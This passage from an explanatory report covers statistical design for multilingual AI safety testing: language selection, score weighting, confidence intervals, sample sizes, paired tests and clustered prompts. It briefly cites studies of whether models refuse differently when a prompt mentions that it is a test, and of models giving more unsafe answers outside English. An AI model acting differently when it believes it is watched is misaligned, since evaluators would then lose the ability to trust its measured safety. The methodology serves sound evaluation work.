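| Indonesian | Austronesian | Latin | South-East Asia | SVO | 2 |
| Tamil | Dravidian | Tamil | South Asia | SOV | 2 |
| Bengali | Indo-European | Bengali | South Asia | SOV | 1 |
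| Russian | Indo-European | Cyrillic | Europe | SVO | 1 |

Under MaxMin, Korean, Thai and Turkish tie for first place. If the developer breaks ties by total distance to the languages on the list, Korean comes first with a total of 30, against 26 for Thai and 25 for Turkish. Thai and Turkish still have a distance of 3 after Korean is added, so they take the next two places. Amharic, Indonesian and Tamil then tie at 2, and Tamil has the largest total.

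The final list is English, Spanish, French, Chinese, Hindi, Arabic, Swahili, Hausa, Korean, Thai, Turkish and Tamil. MaxSum would have selected Amharic instead of Turkish because Amharic, though close to Hausa, is far from nearly all the others.

The list leaves out Indonesian, despite its 200 million speakers, because the rule does not take number of speakers into account. A developer that objects to this should add Indonesian as a main market before running the algorithm, rather than swap it in afterwards.

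With only four places left, choosing languages for diversity is better than drawing them at random from a larger pool. Even if four randomly drawn languages all showed no regression, up to 53% of the pool could still have regressed, so the result would hardly be worth reporting. Random drawing becomes worthwhile at around ten places.

### Weighting the languages in a summary score

If the developer also wants one overall score, it has to decide how much each language counts. *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages* (Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig, 2021) proposed a formula with an adjustable exponent, τ (tau). A language with *n* speakers gets a weight of *n*^τ, divided by the sum of *n*^τ over all languages. Languages count in proportion to their speakers when τ = 1 and equally when τ = 0, and values in between are compromises. The overall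 score is the weighted average of performance, which for a safety test can be the harmless response rate or, equivalently, the failure rate.

This example uses the ten languages and speaker counts in the table at the end of the previous section. The old version of a model has a failure rate of 1% in each language. In the new version, the rate falls to 0.5% in English, rises to 4% in Swahili and stays at 1% in the other eight.

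| τ | Weight of English | Weight of Hindi | Weight of Swahili | New summary failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.7% | 12.3% | 1.5% | 0.89% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 12.3% | 4.2% | 1.03% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 1.25% |

The new version looks safer when languages are weighted by number of speakers, but a quarter worse when they are weighted equally. A developer that chose τ after seeing the results could report either, so it should fix τ beforehand or publish the score at both ends of τ's range. Hindi's weight barely changes with τ, so the choice would make little difference to how a Hindi regression appears.

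The exponent also changes which languages seem most worth improving. Blasi and colleagues found that weighting by speakers favours Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish. Intermediate values favour languages such as Amharic, Bengali and Yoruba, which have many speakers but poor language technology, and values near zero favour very small languages such as North Sami.

Their average covers about 6,500 languages, most of which have no test results for a typical task. The question-answering benchmarks they used covered at most 17 languages, so the score was very low when all languages counted equally. For a safety test, it makes more sense to average only the tested languages and list them, since an untested language isn't necessarily unsafe.

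### Anthropic's seven languages

In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports tests with single harmful and benign prompts in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. The prompts cover 16 policy areas, and the card gives results for five recent models.

The list covers a good range of scripts, since its seven languages use six and only English and French share one. It also includes several of the world's largest languages. Because Anthropic uses the same seven languages for both kinds of prompt, it can check each one for unsafe answers and over-refusals.

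The list covers the range of resource levels much less well. All seven languages are in the top two of Joshi and colleagues' six classes, and none is in the low tier by web share. No language on the list is native to sub-Saharan Africa or South-East Asia, although many people there use English or French. Spanish is also missing, although it has more speakers than Arabic.

These gaps matter because some problems are more common in languages with fewer resources. Vij and colleagues found that two older open models gave invented or garbled answers more often in Farsi, Telugu and Swahili, none of which is among Anthropic's seven.

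Anthropic already tests capability more widely. The system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 introduced Anthropic's first evaluations in low-resource languages, and the company's *Multilingual support* page lists scores for Indonesian, Bengali and Swahili. Claude Opus 5.5's Swahili score is 98.3% of its English score. This suggests that people can use the model in Swahili for real work, including harmful work, but it doesn't show that the model is as safe in Swahili as in English.

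Testing the seven languages is a reasonable way to catch regressions in them. Because Anthropic didn't choose them at random, even perfect results wouldn't put an upper bound on how many other languages had regressed. Adding Indonesian and Swahili would fill both regional gaps, and Swahili would also give the list a language from the low tier.

### Breadth against depth

Adding a language leaves fewer prompts for the others unless the budget grows. If a developer divides its prompts equally among seven languages and then adds two more, each of the original seven loses 22% of its prompts.

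With 12,000 prompts per version, a developer could test 12 languages with 1,000 prompts each or 60 languages with 200 each. The broader test would catch severe failures in languages the narrower one omits, but its minimum detectable change in each language would be a little over 5 percentage points. If ten of the 60 languages were drawn at random from one tier and none showed a regression, the developer could conclude that no more than about a third of the tier had become worse by that much, but could draw no conclusion about smaller regressions.

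More languages also mean more translation and checking. Vij and colleagues' exercise needed over 6,000 newly translated prompts for nine languages, and its headline figures had to exclude some languages with incomplete translations. Uppadhyay and colleagues found a similar trade-off across the field, where the benchmarks that best reflected local culture tended to cover few languages and the broad ones relied heavily on translation from English.

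A developer can use different tests at different stages. *Multilinguality at the Edge* (2026) describes smaller versions of benchmarks for faster checks during development, with the full versions used for final scores. A safety team could likewise run small tests in many languages during training to look for severe failures, then test a shorter list in depth before release. In the example, Hindi needs in-depth testing.

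## How many prompts one language needs

A developer testing Hindi in depth can show with a few hundred prompts that one version of a model rarely fails. Detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2% between two versions takes about 800 to 2,300 prompts, depending on how the developer compares the versions.

These figures assume that the prompts are independent. Many test sets contain groups of related prompts, which provide less information than the same number of independent ones, so these sets need more prompts than the formulas below suggest.

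### The failure rate of one version

In the earlier example, the model gave 5 unsafe answers to 500 harmful Hindi prompts, a failure rate of 1%. If the developer repeated the test with new sets of 500 prompts, the rate would vary slightly, and the *standard error* is the typical size of that variation. The textbook method estimates it from the observed rate as √(0.01 × 0.99 / 500), or 0.44 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed rate, from 0.1% to 1.9%.

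This method is unreliable when failures are rare. With 2 failures in 200 prompts, the interval starts at −0.4%, which is impossible for a failure rate. With no failures, the interval has zero width, as if the developer had proved that the model never fails.

The *Wilson interval* avoids both problems by estimating the scatter from each possible true rate instead of from the observed one. It includes every true rate that puts the observed rate within 1.96 standard errors. For example, a true rate of 2.3% would give a standard error of 0.67 points with 500 prompts. The observed 1% is 1.94 standard errors below 2.3%, so 2.3% is inside the interval. A true rate of 2.4% is just outside it. For an observed rate *p* and *n* prompts, with *z* = 1.96, the two ends of the interval are:

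[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 5 failures in 500, this gives 0.4% to 2.3%.

The choice of interval method matters much less when the rate is further from 0% or 100%. For 264 successes in 300 attempts, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives a textbook interval of 84.3% to 91.7% and a Wilson interval of 83.8% to 91.2%. But safety slices usually have rates close to zero, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for any test with fewer than a few hundred prompts.

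If a slice produces no failures in *n* prompts, the developer can say with 95% confidence that its true failure rate is at most about 3/*n*. This is called the *rule of three*. With a true failure rate of *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* prompts is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives almost exactly 3/*n*. With 75 prompts the upper limit is 4%, and with 300 it is 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take 3,000 prompts with no failures.

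The Wilson interval's upper limit is slightly higher than the rule of three's, because the interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end while the rule of three puts the whole 5% at the top. In *LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark of formatting errors, two small models made no errors of one kind, giving a Wilson upper limit of 2.1%. That limit implies about 180 prompts, for which the rule of three gives 1.7%.

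A perfect score on a small set of prompts is weak evidence of safety, because a model with a true failure rate of 2% still has a 22% chance of passing 75 prompts without a failure.

### Seventy-five prompts in six languages

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) reports a test of this size on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The prompts came from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. A translation model put them into five languages, and a small grader model labelled the answers. Gaikwad left out the requests for copyrighted text, which left 75 prompts per language. Those requests measured ability rather than safety, because the model could recite English song lyrics but couldn't write fluent Yoruba ones.

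The last two columns of the table are calculated from Gaikwad's counts. The *p-value* is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap from English at least as large as the one observed, in either direction.

| Language | Unsafe answers out of 75 | Failure rate | 95% Wilson interval | P-value against English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 0% | 0% to 4.9% | |
| Tagalog | 5 | 6.7% | 2.9% to 14.7% | 0.058 |
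| Hindi | 7 | 9.3% | 4.6% to 18.0% | 0.013 |
| Yoruba | 7 | 9.3% | 4.6% to 18.0% | 0.013 |
| Swahili | 8 | 10.7% | 5.5% to 19.7% | 0.006 |
| Bengali | 8 | 10.7% | 5.5% to 19.7% | 0.006 |

These p-values come from *Fisher's exact test*, a more precise version of the coin-toss calculation used earlier for 200 prompts. English and Swahili together had 8 failures among 150 answers, all in Swahili. If the language made no difference, the first failure would have a 75/150 chance of being in Swahili, the second 74/149, and so on down to 68/143. Multiplying the eight fractions gives 0.0032, and doubling that to allow for all eight being in English gives 0.0064. This is well below 5%, so the difference is significant. The same calculation for Tagalog's five failures gives 0.058, which is just too high to be significant.

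Swahili and Tagalog differ by only three failures, and chance alone would produce a gap that large more than half the time, so these results don't show that the model is less safe in Swahili but not in Tagalog. Whether two intervals overlap is also not a reliable test of significance. Hindi and English differ significantly, even though the Hindi interval starts at 4.6%, below the top of the English one.

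Gaikwad therefore puts little weight on any single language and relies on the pooled result, in which the model failed on 35 of 375 non-English prompts and none of the 75 English ones. If language made no difference, all 35 failures would fall outside English by chance only 0.13% of the time. The true probability is probably somewhat higher, because the 375 prompts are 75 requests in five translations and so aren't independent. The pooled result supports the claim that this model is less safe outside English, at least with these translations and this grader, but it can't show which languages are worst.

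### Two versions tested on different prompts

A developer looking for a regression compares two versions of a model in one language. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) brought wide attention to how often language research makes such comparisons with too few examples. They estimated that SST-2, a test with 1,821 examples, could reliably detect an improvement of about 1 percentage point over the best model of the time, but the improvements researchers had claimed on it averaged 0.57 points.

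Small tests also exaggerate the changes they detect. In the earlier example with 200 prompts per version, the smallest gap the test flags is 6 failures against 0, or 3 percentage points. A true rise from 1% to 2% is only 1 point, so whenever the test flagged that rise, it would report at least three times the true size.

To avoid this, the developer can calculate the number of prompts in advance. Suppose it tests the old version on *n* prompts and the new version on *n* different ones. Call the true failure rates *p*₁ and *p*₂. Each observed rate has a variance (the square of its standard error) of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The variances of independent results add up, so the standard error of the difference between the two rates is:

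SE = √([*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *n*)

At the 5% level, the test flags a difference of more than 1.96 standard errors. If the true change were exactly that size, about half of all tests would fall short of the threshold by chance, so the power would be only 50%. For 80% power, the true change has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, because a normally distributed result falls more than 0.84 standard errors below its average only 20% of the time. The true change must therefore equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for *n* gives:

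*n* = 2.80² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

For a rise from 1% to 2%, the part in square brackets is 0.0099 + 0.0196 = 0.0295, and the change squared is 0.0001. Since 2.80² is about 7.85, the formula gives about 2,320 prompts per version.

| Old failure rate | New failure rate | Prompts per version |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 7,750 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,320 |
| 1% | 3% | 770 |
| 1% | 5% | 280 |
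| 5% | 6% | 8,160 |
| 5% | 7% | 2,210 |

Detecting a change half as large takes roughly four times as many prompts, because random scatter shrinks only with the square root of the number of prompts. The exact factor is below four because a smaller rise also means a lower new failure rate, and lower rates scatter less. Going from a 2-point rise to a 1-point rise multiplies the sample by 3.7 if the old rate is 5%, and by 3.0 if it is 1%.

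The same effect explains why detecting a 2-point rise takes 770 prompts when the old rate is 1% but 2,210 when it is 5%. Over-refusal rates are often higher than failure rates, so detecting a change of the same size may take more legitimate prompts than harmful ones.

Many programs do this calculation, but it is worth checking that the one used gives close to 2,300, and not 1,150, for a comparison of 1% with 2%. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, reports that three common tools, including G\*Power, return 736 for a comparison of 65% with 60%, about half of what the formula gives. G\*Power doesn't seem to have this problem in general. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) used it to plan a comparison of 50% with 57% and got 796 per condition, close to the formula's 793.

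### Two versions tested on the same prompts

Developers usually give both versions the same prompts. The formula above then overstates how many prompts they need, because both versions tend to fail on the harder ones. A *paired comparison* removes this shared variation by matching the two versions' results on each prompt.

Most prompts get the same label from both versions, and only those whose labels differ show a change. A prompt newly fails if the old version answered it safely and the new one doesn't, and it is newly fixed if the opposite happens. *McNemar's test* checks whether the number of prompts that newly fail differs significantly from the number newly fixed.

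Let *b* be the share of prompts that newly fail and *c* the share that are newly fixed. The failure rate rises by *b* − *c*. To find the scatter, score each prompt +1 if it newly fails, −1 if it is newly fixed and 0 otherwise. The average score is *b* − *c*. The average squared score is *b* + *c*, because both +1 and −1 square to 1. Variance is the average square minus the square of the average, so it is *b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)². The same reasoning as before then gives:

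*n* = 2.80² × [*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²] / (*b* − *c*)²

Suppose 1.2% of the Hindi prompts newly fail and 0.2% are newly fixed, so the failure rate rises from 1% to 2%. The part in square brackets is then 0.014 − 0.0001 = 0.0139, and the formula gives about 1,100 prompts, less than half the earlier figure. The reduction in prompts to translate is even larger, because a test with separate prompts for each version would need 4,640 in all.

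The number of prompts that pairing saves depends on how often the versions disagree. In every row of this table, the failure rate rises from 1% to 2%.

| Newly fail | Newly fixed | Total disagreement | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 0% | 1.0% | 780 |
| 1.2% | 0.2% | 1.4% | 1,100 |
| 1.5% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 1,560 |
| 1.98% | 0.98% | 2.96% | 2,320 |

In the first row, the new version fails on every prompt the old one failed and on an equal number of others, and pairing cuts the required sample to a third. In the last row, the two versions' failures are unrelated, so pairing does not reduce the sample. When Kotawala compared five open models in pairs on four standard benchmarks, pairing reduced the required sample by a median factor of 2.15. Two versions of one model may well agree more often than these models did.

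Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a more general formula, which also covers tests that put each prompt to the model several times. (Kotawala describes Miller's formula as unpaired, but it is for paired comparisons.) Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, divides the variance into two parts:

*n* = 2.80² × (*ω*² + *σ*₁²/*K*₁ + *σ*₂²/*K*₂) / *δ*²

Here *δ* is the change to detect. The term *ω*² measures how much the underlying gap between the versions varies from prompt to prompt. The *σ*² terms measure the randomness in each version's answers to the same prompt, and *K* is the number of answers per prompt. When each version answers each prompt once and the answers are labeled safe or unsafe, the part in brackets equals the variance in McNemar's formula.

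Collecting more answers per prompt reduces the variance between answers to the same prompt, but not the variance that comes from the choice of prompts. In one of Miller's examples, a test of 198 questions could detect a difference as small as 13.2 points with one answer per question, and about 7.5 points with ten.

In another example, Miller finds that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, and suggests that new tests have at least 1,000. Miller assumes a variance of 0.11, which is reasonable for a test of ability on which two models often get different questions right. The variance in the Hindi example is only 0.0139, so 1,000 prompts would be enough to detect a rise of about 1 point.

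Both paired formulas require the result for each prompt, so an outsider who has only the published rates must use the unpaired one. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) had this problem when checking the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a general knowledge test with 14,042 questions. Even with that many questions, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking weren't significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. Some of those three might have been significant with question-by-question results.

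### Estimating disagreement from a pilot

The paired formula requires an estimate of how often the two versions will disagree. The developer can get one from a *pilot*, a small trial run in which both versions answer some of the prompts. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) used a pilot to plan its experiments. Two set-ups of a model gave different answers to 32.5% of the pilot's mathematics problems, and the paper used this share as an upper limit on the variance.

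The developer should take only the disagreement rate from the pilot and choose the change to detect separately, because a pilot estimates that change very poorly. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026), which tests whether models behave differently when a prompt mentions that it is part of a test, took both numbers from a pilot of 20 requests. Refusals under the test wording and a neutral wording disagreed 18.2% of the time, and the refusal rates differed by 11.8 points, so the paper forecast that 103 trials would be needed. For the test wording and a wording that mentioned a live user, disagreement was similar (20.7%), but the refusal rates differed by only 4.3 points, and the forecast was 884 trials. Almost all of the gap between the two forecasts comes from these differences in refusal rate, which were measured on just 20 requests.

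Card and colleagues also warn against calculating a finished test's power from the change it found. A test that found almost no change will then always seem to have had little power, even if it could have caught a small regression.

Even the disagreement rate is hard to estimate when failures are rare. If the true rate is 1.4%, a pilot of 300 Hindi prompts will produce about four disagreements, and the Wilson interval for 4 in 300 is 0.5% to 3.4%. That range covers every row of the table above. A developer with records from earlier releases can get a better estimate by counting how often the last two versions disagreed on the full test. Card and colleagues found that agreement between models carries over well to new questions of the same kind. Among the models submitted to one reading-comprehension test, agreement rates on the practice questions and the final questions correlated at 0.99.

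Without such records, the developer can plan for the worst case. The total disagreement can't exceed the sum of the two failure rates, which is 3% for a rise from 1% to 2%. The paired formula then gives about 2,350 prompts.

Running the old version twice also helps. Models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same version can pass a prompt on one run and fail it on another. If the old version's 1% failure rate comes from failing half the time on 2% of prompts, two runs of that version will give different results on 1% of all prompts. Results from two different versions will probably differ at least that often. Developers can reduce this randomness by lowering a setting called the temperature, but Miller advises against it because it changes the behaviour the test is supposed to measure.

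### When to use exact tests and simulation

The formulas assume that results follow a bell curve, which is a poor approximation when there are few failures or disagreements. An exact version of McNemar's test avoids this assumption by applying the earlier coin-toss calculation to the disagreements. Five disagreements in the same direction give a p-value of 0.063, so a test needs at least six disagreements to reach significance at the 5% level.

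With few prompts in a language, small changes in refusal rates cannot reach statistical significance. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) used McNemar's test separately in English and five Indian languages, with 199 harmful prompts in each, to see whether mentioning a test changed how often models refused. Under the exact version of McNemar's test, a significant result would need at least six prompts to change in the same direction, so a shift of less than 3 points in any one language could not be significant.

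The two versions of the test can also disagree in larger samples when a result is close to the significance threshold. Kotawala describes a gap of 0.46 points between two models on a benchmark with 10,042 questions. The approximate McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.049 and the exact test gives 0.054. A developer should choose the test before seeing the results.

Chandrahas's software, *evalci*, uses the exact test when there are fewer than 25 disagreements. That includes the Hindi example, where 1,100 prompts with 1.4% disagreement produce only about 15. The exact test lowers the power from 80% to about 78%, and using about 1,150 prompts restores it. With separate sets of prompts, Fisher's test also requires more prompts. A standard correction for it raises the 2,320 prompts to about 2,510, and the 280 prompts needed to detect a rise from 1% to 5% to about 330.

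*Simulation* works even when no formula fits. Card and colleagues recommend it as a general method, and for the Hindi example it works like this:

1. Assume that 1.2% of prompts newly fail, 0.2% are newly fixed and 98.6% don't change.
2. Have a computer draw 1,100 imaginary prompts at random with these probabilities.
3. Run the exact test on the result and record whether it flags a regression.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The share of runs that flag a regression is the power.

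If the share is too low, the developer increases the number of prompts and tries again. The method also works for more complicated plans, such as repeating any test that raises a flag and acting only if the second test raises one too. If the level of disagreement is a guess, the developer can try several levels to see how much the answer depends on it. Two free programs released in 2026, evalci and sk-power, include simulations of this kind. *How Many Samples Do We Need?* (Basile, Sarvazyan and González, 2026) presents sk-power, which is designed to help researchers estimate minimum detectable changes before running a test.

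### Choosing a change worth detecting

A sensible target for the test is the smallest regression that would make the developer delay the release or fix the model. Suppose people send the model 100,000 harmful requests in Hindi each month. A rise in unsafe answers from 1% to 2% would mean 1,000 more of them a month, and a rise from 1% to 1.1% would mean 100 more. If those answers could help someone build a weapon, even 100 might be too many. But with separate prompts for each version, catching a rise of 0.1 points would take about 163,000 prompts per version, so the developer would need another safeguard, such as a filter that checks answers before users see them.

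If the budget is fixed, the developer can instead calculate the smallest rise in the failure rate that the test can reliably detect. If the old version fails 1% of the time and each version gets different prompts, a test with 500 prompts per version can detect a rise of about 2.7 percentage points, and one with 1,000 can detect a rise of about 1.7. If the release decision depends on detecting a smaller rise than that, the test isn't worth running at either size.

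The usual 5% significance level and 80% power are also choices. In safety testing, missing a regression may be worse than investigating a false alarm. Raising the power to 90% increases the sample by about a third, from 1,100 to 1,460 prompts in the paired example.

A *one-sided test* needs a smaller sample. The tests so far have been two-sided, so they can detect a change in either direction. A developer that only wants to know whether the model has become less safe can put the whole 5% significance level on that side, which lowers the threshold from 1.96 to 1.645 standard errors. This reduces the sample by about a fifth, from 2,320 to 1,820 with separate prompts and from 1,100 to 860 with paired ones. However, it also doubles the rate of false alarms about regressions, and the developer can no longer call an improvement significant.

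The developer must choose between a one-sided and a two-sided test before seeing the results. In Gaikwad's data, the difference between Tagalog and English has a p-value of 0.058 in a two-sided test but 0.029 in a one-sided test, so someone who chose afterwards could have reported the difference as either significant or not significant.

A developer may also want evidence that the model hasn't become much less safe in Hindi, which a non-significant test result doesn't provide. The developer can get it by checking whether the upper end of the confidence interval for the change in failure rate is below the largest acceptable rise. If that limit is 1 percentage point, and the two versions are equally safe but disagree on 1.4% of prompts, about 1,100 prompts give an 80% chance of passing this check.

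### When the model passes almost every prompt

Adding prompts doesn't help much if they are too easy to refuse. Most models refuse a blunt request for bomb-making instructions, and a version with moderately weakened safeguards may still refuse it. If every prompt is like that, the original and weakened versions will both score close to 100%, and the test will miss the regression.

*Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) includes a comparison, unrelated to safety, of two ways of wording the instructions. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly rejected all 18 flawed items with both wordings. No item's result changed, so the p-value was 1, but the confidence interval for the difference still ran from −18 to +18 percentage points.

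Using harder prompts can reduce the number needed to detect a regression. Suppose 90% of the Hindi prompts are so blunt that neither version ever fails on them, and on the other 10% the failure rate rises from 10% to 20%. Across all the Hindi prompts, the rate rises only from 1% to 2%. If each version is tested on separate prompts, detecting that rise takes 2,320 prompts per version. If the developer uses only the harder kind, about 200 per version are enough. Gaikwad's results show a milder form of this pattern, in which the third of the prompts that came with a supporting passage of text produced 24 of the 35 failures.

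The failure rate on a slice of hard prompts doesn't estimate how often ordinary users get unsafe answers, so it shouldn't appear beside the rates from ordinary slices. The developer should also keep some blunt prompts, in case an update breaks the safeguards so badly that the model starts answering them.

The choice of hard prompts can also bias the comparison. If the developer picks prompts that the old version failed, some of those failures will have been due to chance. The new version will then fail on fewer of them even if it is no safer, which could hide a real regression. Before their experiment starts, Burnat and Davidson sort prompts by how often a separate reference model refuses them, so that difficulty isn't defined by the results being compared. For a Hindi slice, the reference model should answer the prompts in Hindi, since a request that is easy to refuse in English may not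 be easy to refuse in Hindi.

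## When prompts are not independent of one another

The sample sizes in the previous section were calculated as if every Hindi prompt were a separate piece of evidence. But good prompts are expensive, so test builders often get more data from a small set of requests by wording one request in ten ways, collecting several answers to the same prompt, or translating one prompt into many languages. If one answer is unsafe, some of the related answers probably will be too.

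### The design effect

Suppose the developer writes 100 harmful requests in Hindi and words each in ten ways, which makes 1,000 prompts. The *intraclass correlation*, ρ (rho), measures how alike the results from one request are. It is 0 if the result for one wording reveals nothing about the others, and 1 if all ten wordings always get the same label. With *m* prompts per request, the variance of the failure rate is larger than for independent prompts by a factor called the *design effect*:

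design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

The formula comes from the variance of a sum. The sum of ten independent results, each with variance σ², has variance 10σ². If every pair of results has correlation ρ, each result adds a further ρσ² for each of the other nine, so the variance becomes 10σ² × (1 + 9ρ).

With a correlation of ρ = 0.3 between wordings of the same request, the design effect is 3.7, and the 1,000 responses provide about as much information as 270 independent ones. At a failure rate of 1%, the standard error rises from 0.31 to 0.61 percentage points. When one wording gets an unsafe answer, any other wording of the same request has a 31% chance of getting one too, instead of the 1% expected if responses were independent.

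Adding more wordings hardly helps. Ten more for each request would raise the effective sample size from 270 to about 300, and no number of wordings could raise it above 333 (100/0.3). Adding a hundred more requests with ten wordings each would double the 270. With ten wordings per request, detecting a rise from 1% to 2% using separate prompts for each version would take about 8,600 prompts per version, instead of the 2,320 needed if prompts were independent. The same formula applies in a paired comparison, but ρ measures how alike the *changes* are across wordings of a request.

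The correlation varies widely between tests. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, repeatedly drew 100 problems from a mathematics test built from templates and scored a small model on them. When each problem came from a different template, the score typically varied by 2.7 points from draw to draw. With ten templates and ten variants of each, it varied by 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% confidence intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. The correlation was about 0.74, compared with only about 0.04 for coding tasks grouped by software project. Neither figure is much help in predicting the correlation among harmful requests in Hindi, so the developer should estimate ρ from its own earlier tests.

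A perfect score is also weaker evidence when prompts are related. With no failures in 1,000 independent responses, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.3%. But if those responses come from 100 requests, a cautious developer would count the requests, which raises the limit to 3%. Dividing 3 by the effective sample size of 270 gives 1.1% as a rough guide. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) advises against using an effective sample size in an exact interval, which requires a whole number of independent trials, and recommends a model that allows each group its own failure rate.

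### Measuring the error from the results

Once the results are in, the developer can calculate a *clustered standard error*, which takes account of how the failures bunch together:

1. For each request, count the failures and subtract the number expected from the overall rate. With ten wordings and a rate of 1%, the expected number is 0.1.
2. Square these differences and add them up over all requests.
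3. Take the square root and divide by the total number of responses.

Suppose the 1,000 responses include ten failures, five from one request, three from another and one each from two more. The average is 0.1 failures per request, so the differences from the average are 4.9, 2.9, 0.9 and 0.9 for these four requests and −0.1 for each of the other 96. Their squares add up to 35, so the clustered standard error is √35/1,000, or 0.59 percentage points. The ordinary formula gives 0.31 points. If the ten failures had come from ten different requests, the clustered standard error would have been 0.30 points.

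To test for a regression, the developer does the same with changes. For each request, they take the number of wordings that newly fail and subtract the number that are newly fixed.

Accounting for clustering can make the standard error much larger. Miller calculated clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models. The clustered one was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with about 16 questions per passage, but only 1.10 times on another reading test with about three questions per passage.

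Resampling whole requests gives a confidence interval without a formula. A computer draws 100 requests at random from the 100 in the test, putting each one back before the next draw, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The sample includes every wording of each request drawn. The computer calculates the change in failure rate, repeats the process thousands of times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Chandrahas's evalci has a function for this.

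Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, used this method to compare versions of two open models, with six paraphrases of most questions. To check the method, Kaplan had each version answer every prompt twice and compared the two sets of answers, for which the true difference is zero. On questions about self-interest, 2 of the 40 intervals excluded zero, the number expected at a 5% significance level.

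A group has to include everything derived from the same request. Qiu's 250 templates, for example, came from only 100 original questions, each adapted to two or three levels of difficulty. Qiu at first split the templates within each level into two sets that were meant to be separate, and found that most of the original questions in the smaller set also appeared in the larger one.

Both methods also need a reasonable number of groups. With only ten templates, Qiu's resampled intervals contained the true score 85% of the time instead of the intended 95%. Widening the ordinary intervals with a correlation estimated from other questions worked better.

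Rare failures cause a similar problem even with 100 requests. In the example above, 37% of the resamples would leave out the request that produced half of the failures. A simple alternative is to count each request once, as a new failure or a new fix depending on which is more common among its wordings, and apply the exact McNemar test to those counts. This discards some information, but it avoids treating five failures on one request as five separate pieces of evidence.

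### Prompt noise and answer noise

Repeated answers to one prompt form a group, just as paraphrases do. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when models name individuals, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers provided about as much information as 407 independent ones.

Repeating a prompt can still be worthwhile. Miller's sample-size formula includes two kinds of variance, *answer noise*, which comes from randomness in the model's answers, and *prompt noise*, which comes from the choice of prompts. Averaging over repeated answers reduces the answer noise but not the prompt noise, because the prompts stay the same.

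Suppose the old version fails half the time on 2% of Hindi prompts and never on the rest. The new version fails half the time on those prompts and on another 2%, so its failure rate rises from 1% to 2%. In the formula, the prompt variance *ω*² is 0.0049, and the answer variances are 0.005 for the old version and 0.010 for the new one, so answer noise makes up three quarters of the total variance. The table shows what the developer needs for 80% power if both versions answer the same prompts.

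| Answers per prompt from each version | Prompts needed | Answers needed from each version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,560 | 1,560 |
| 2 | 970 | 1,940 |
| 5 | 620 | 3,100 |
| 10 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Unlimited | 385 | Unlimited |

Collecting ten answers per prompt cuts the number of prompts needed by two thirds but more than triples the number of answers to generate and grade. With fewer than 385 prompts, no number of answers per prompt would be enough.

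If prompts cost nothing, the developer should use a new prompt for every answer, because a new prompt reduces both kinds of noise. If prompts are expensive, the most economical number of answers per prompt is roughly:

*K* = √(cost of a prompt / cost of an answer × answer variance / prompt variance)

If writing, translating and checking a Hindi prompt costs 30 times as much as getting and grading one answer from each version, the best *K* is √(30 × 0.015/0.0049), or about 10. Reusing the prompts for several releases lowers their cost per test, so the best *K* falls.

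Studies of accuracy tests suggest that repeating questions is more useful for comparing models than for scoring one. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimated scores on a general knowledge test with a fixed number of model calls. Asking every question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a plan that added new questions first.

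In a paired comparison of two similar models, however, much of the prompt noise cancels out. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that most of the remaining noise is usually answer noise. On a coding test with 164 questions, a typical pair of models had to differ by about 8 points for a paired comparison to be significant. Averaging over many answers to each question lowered that threshold to 2–4 points.

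Wang had no data on safety tests, where the balance may be different. If an update makes the model fail the same Hindi prompts every time, repeating them gains almost nothing because there is little answer noise to remove. The developer can check for this by repeating a small share of the prompts. Repeats can also narrow the interval directly. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that divides a fixed budget between new tasks and repeated runs, then uses the disagreement between runs to set the width of the interval. On a coding test, the method's intervals were typically about 31% narrower than those from uniform random sampling with the same number of answers.

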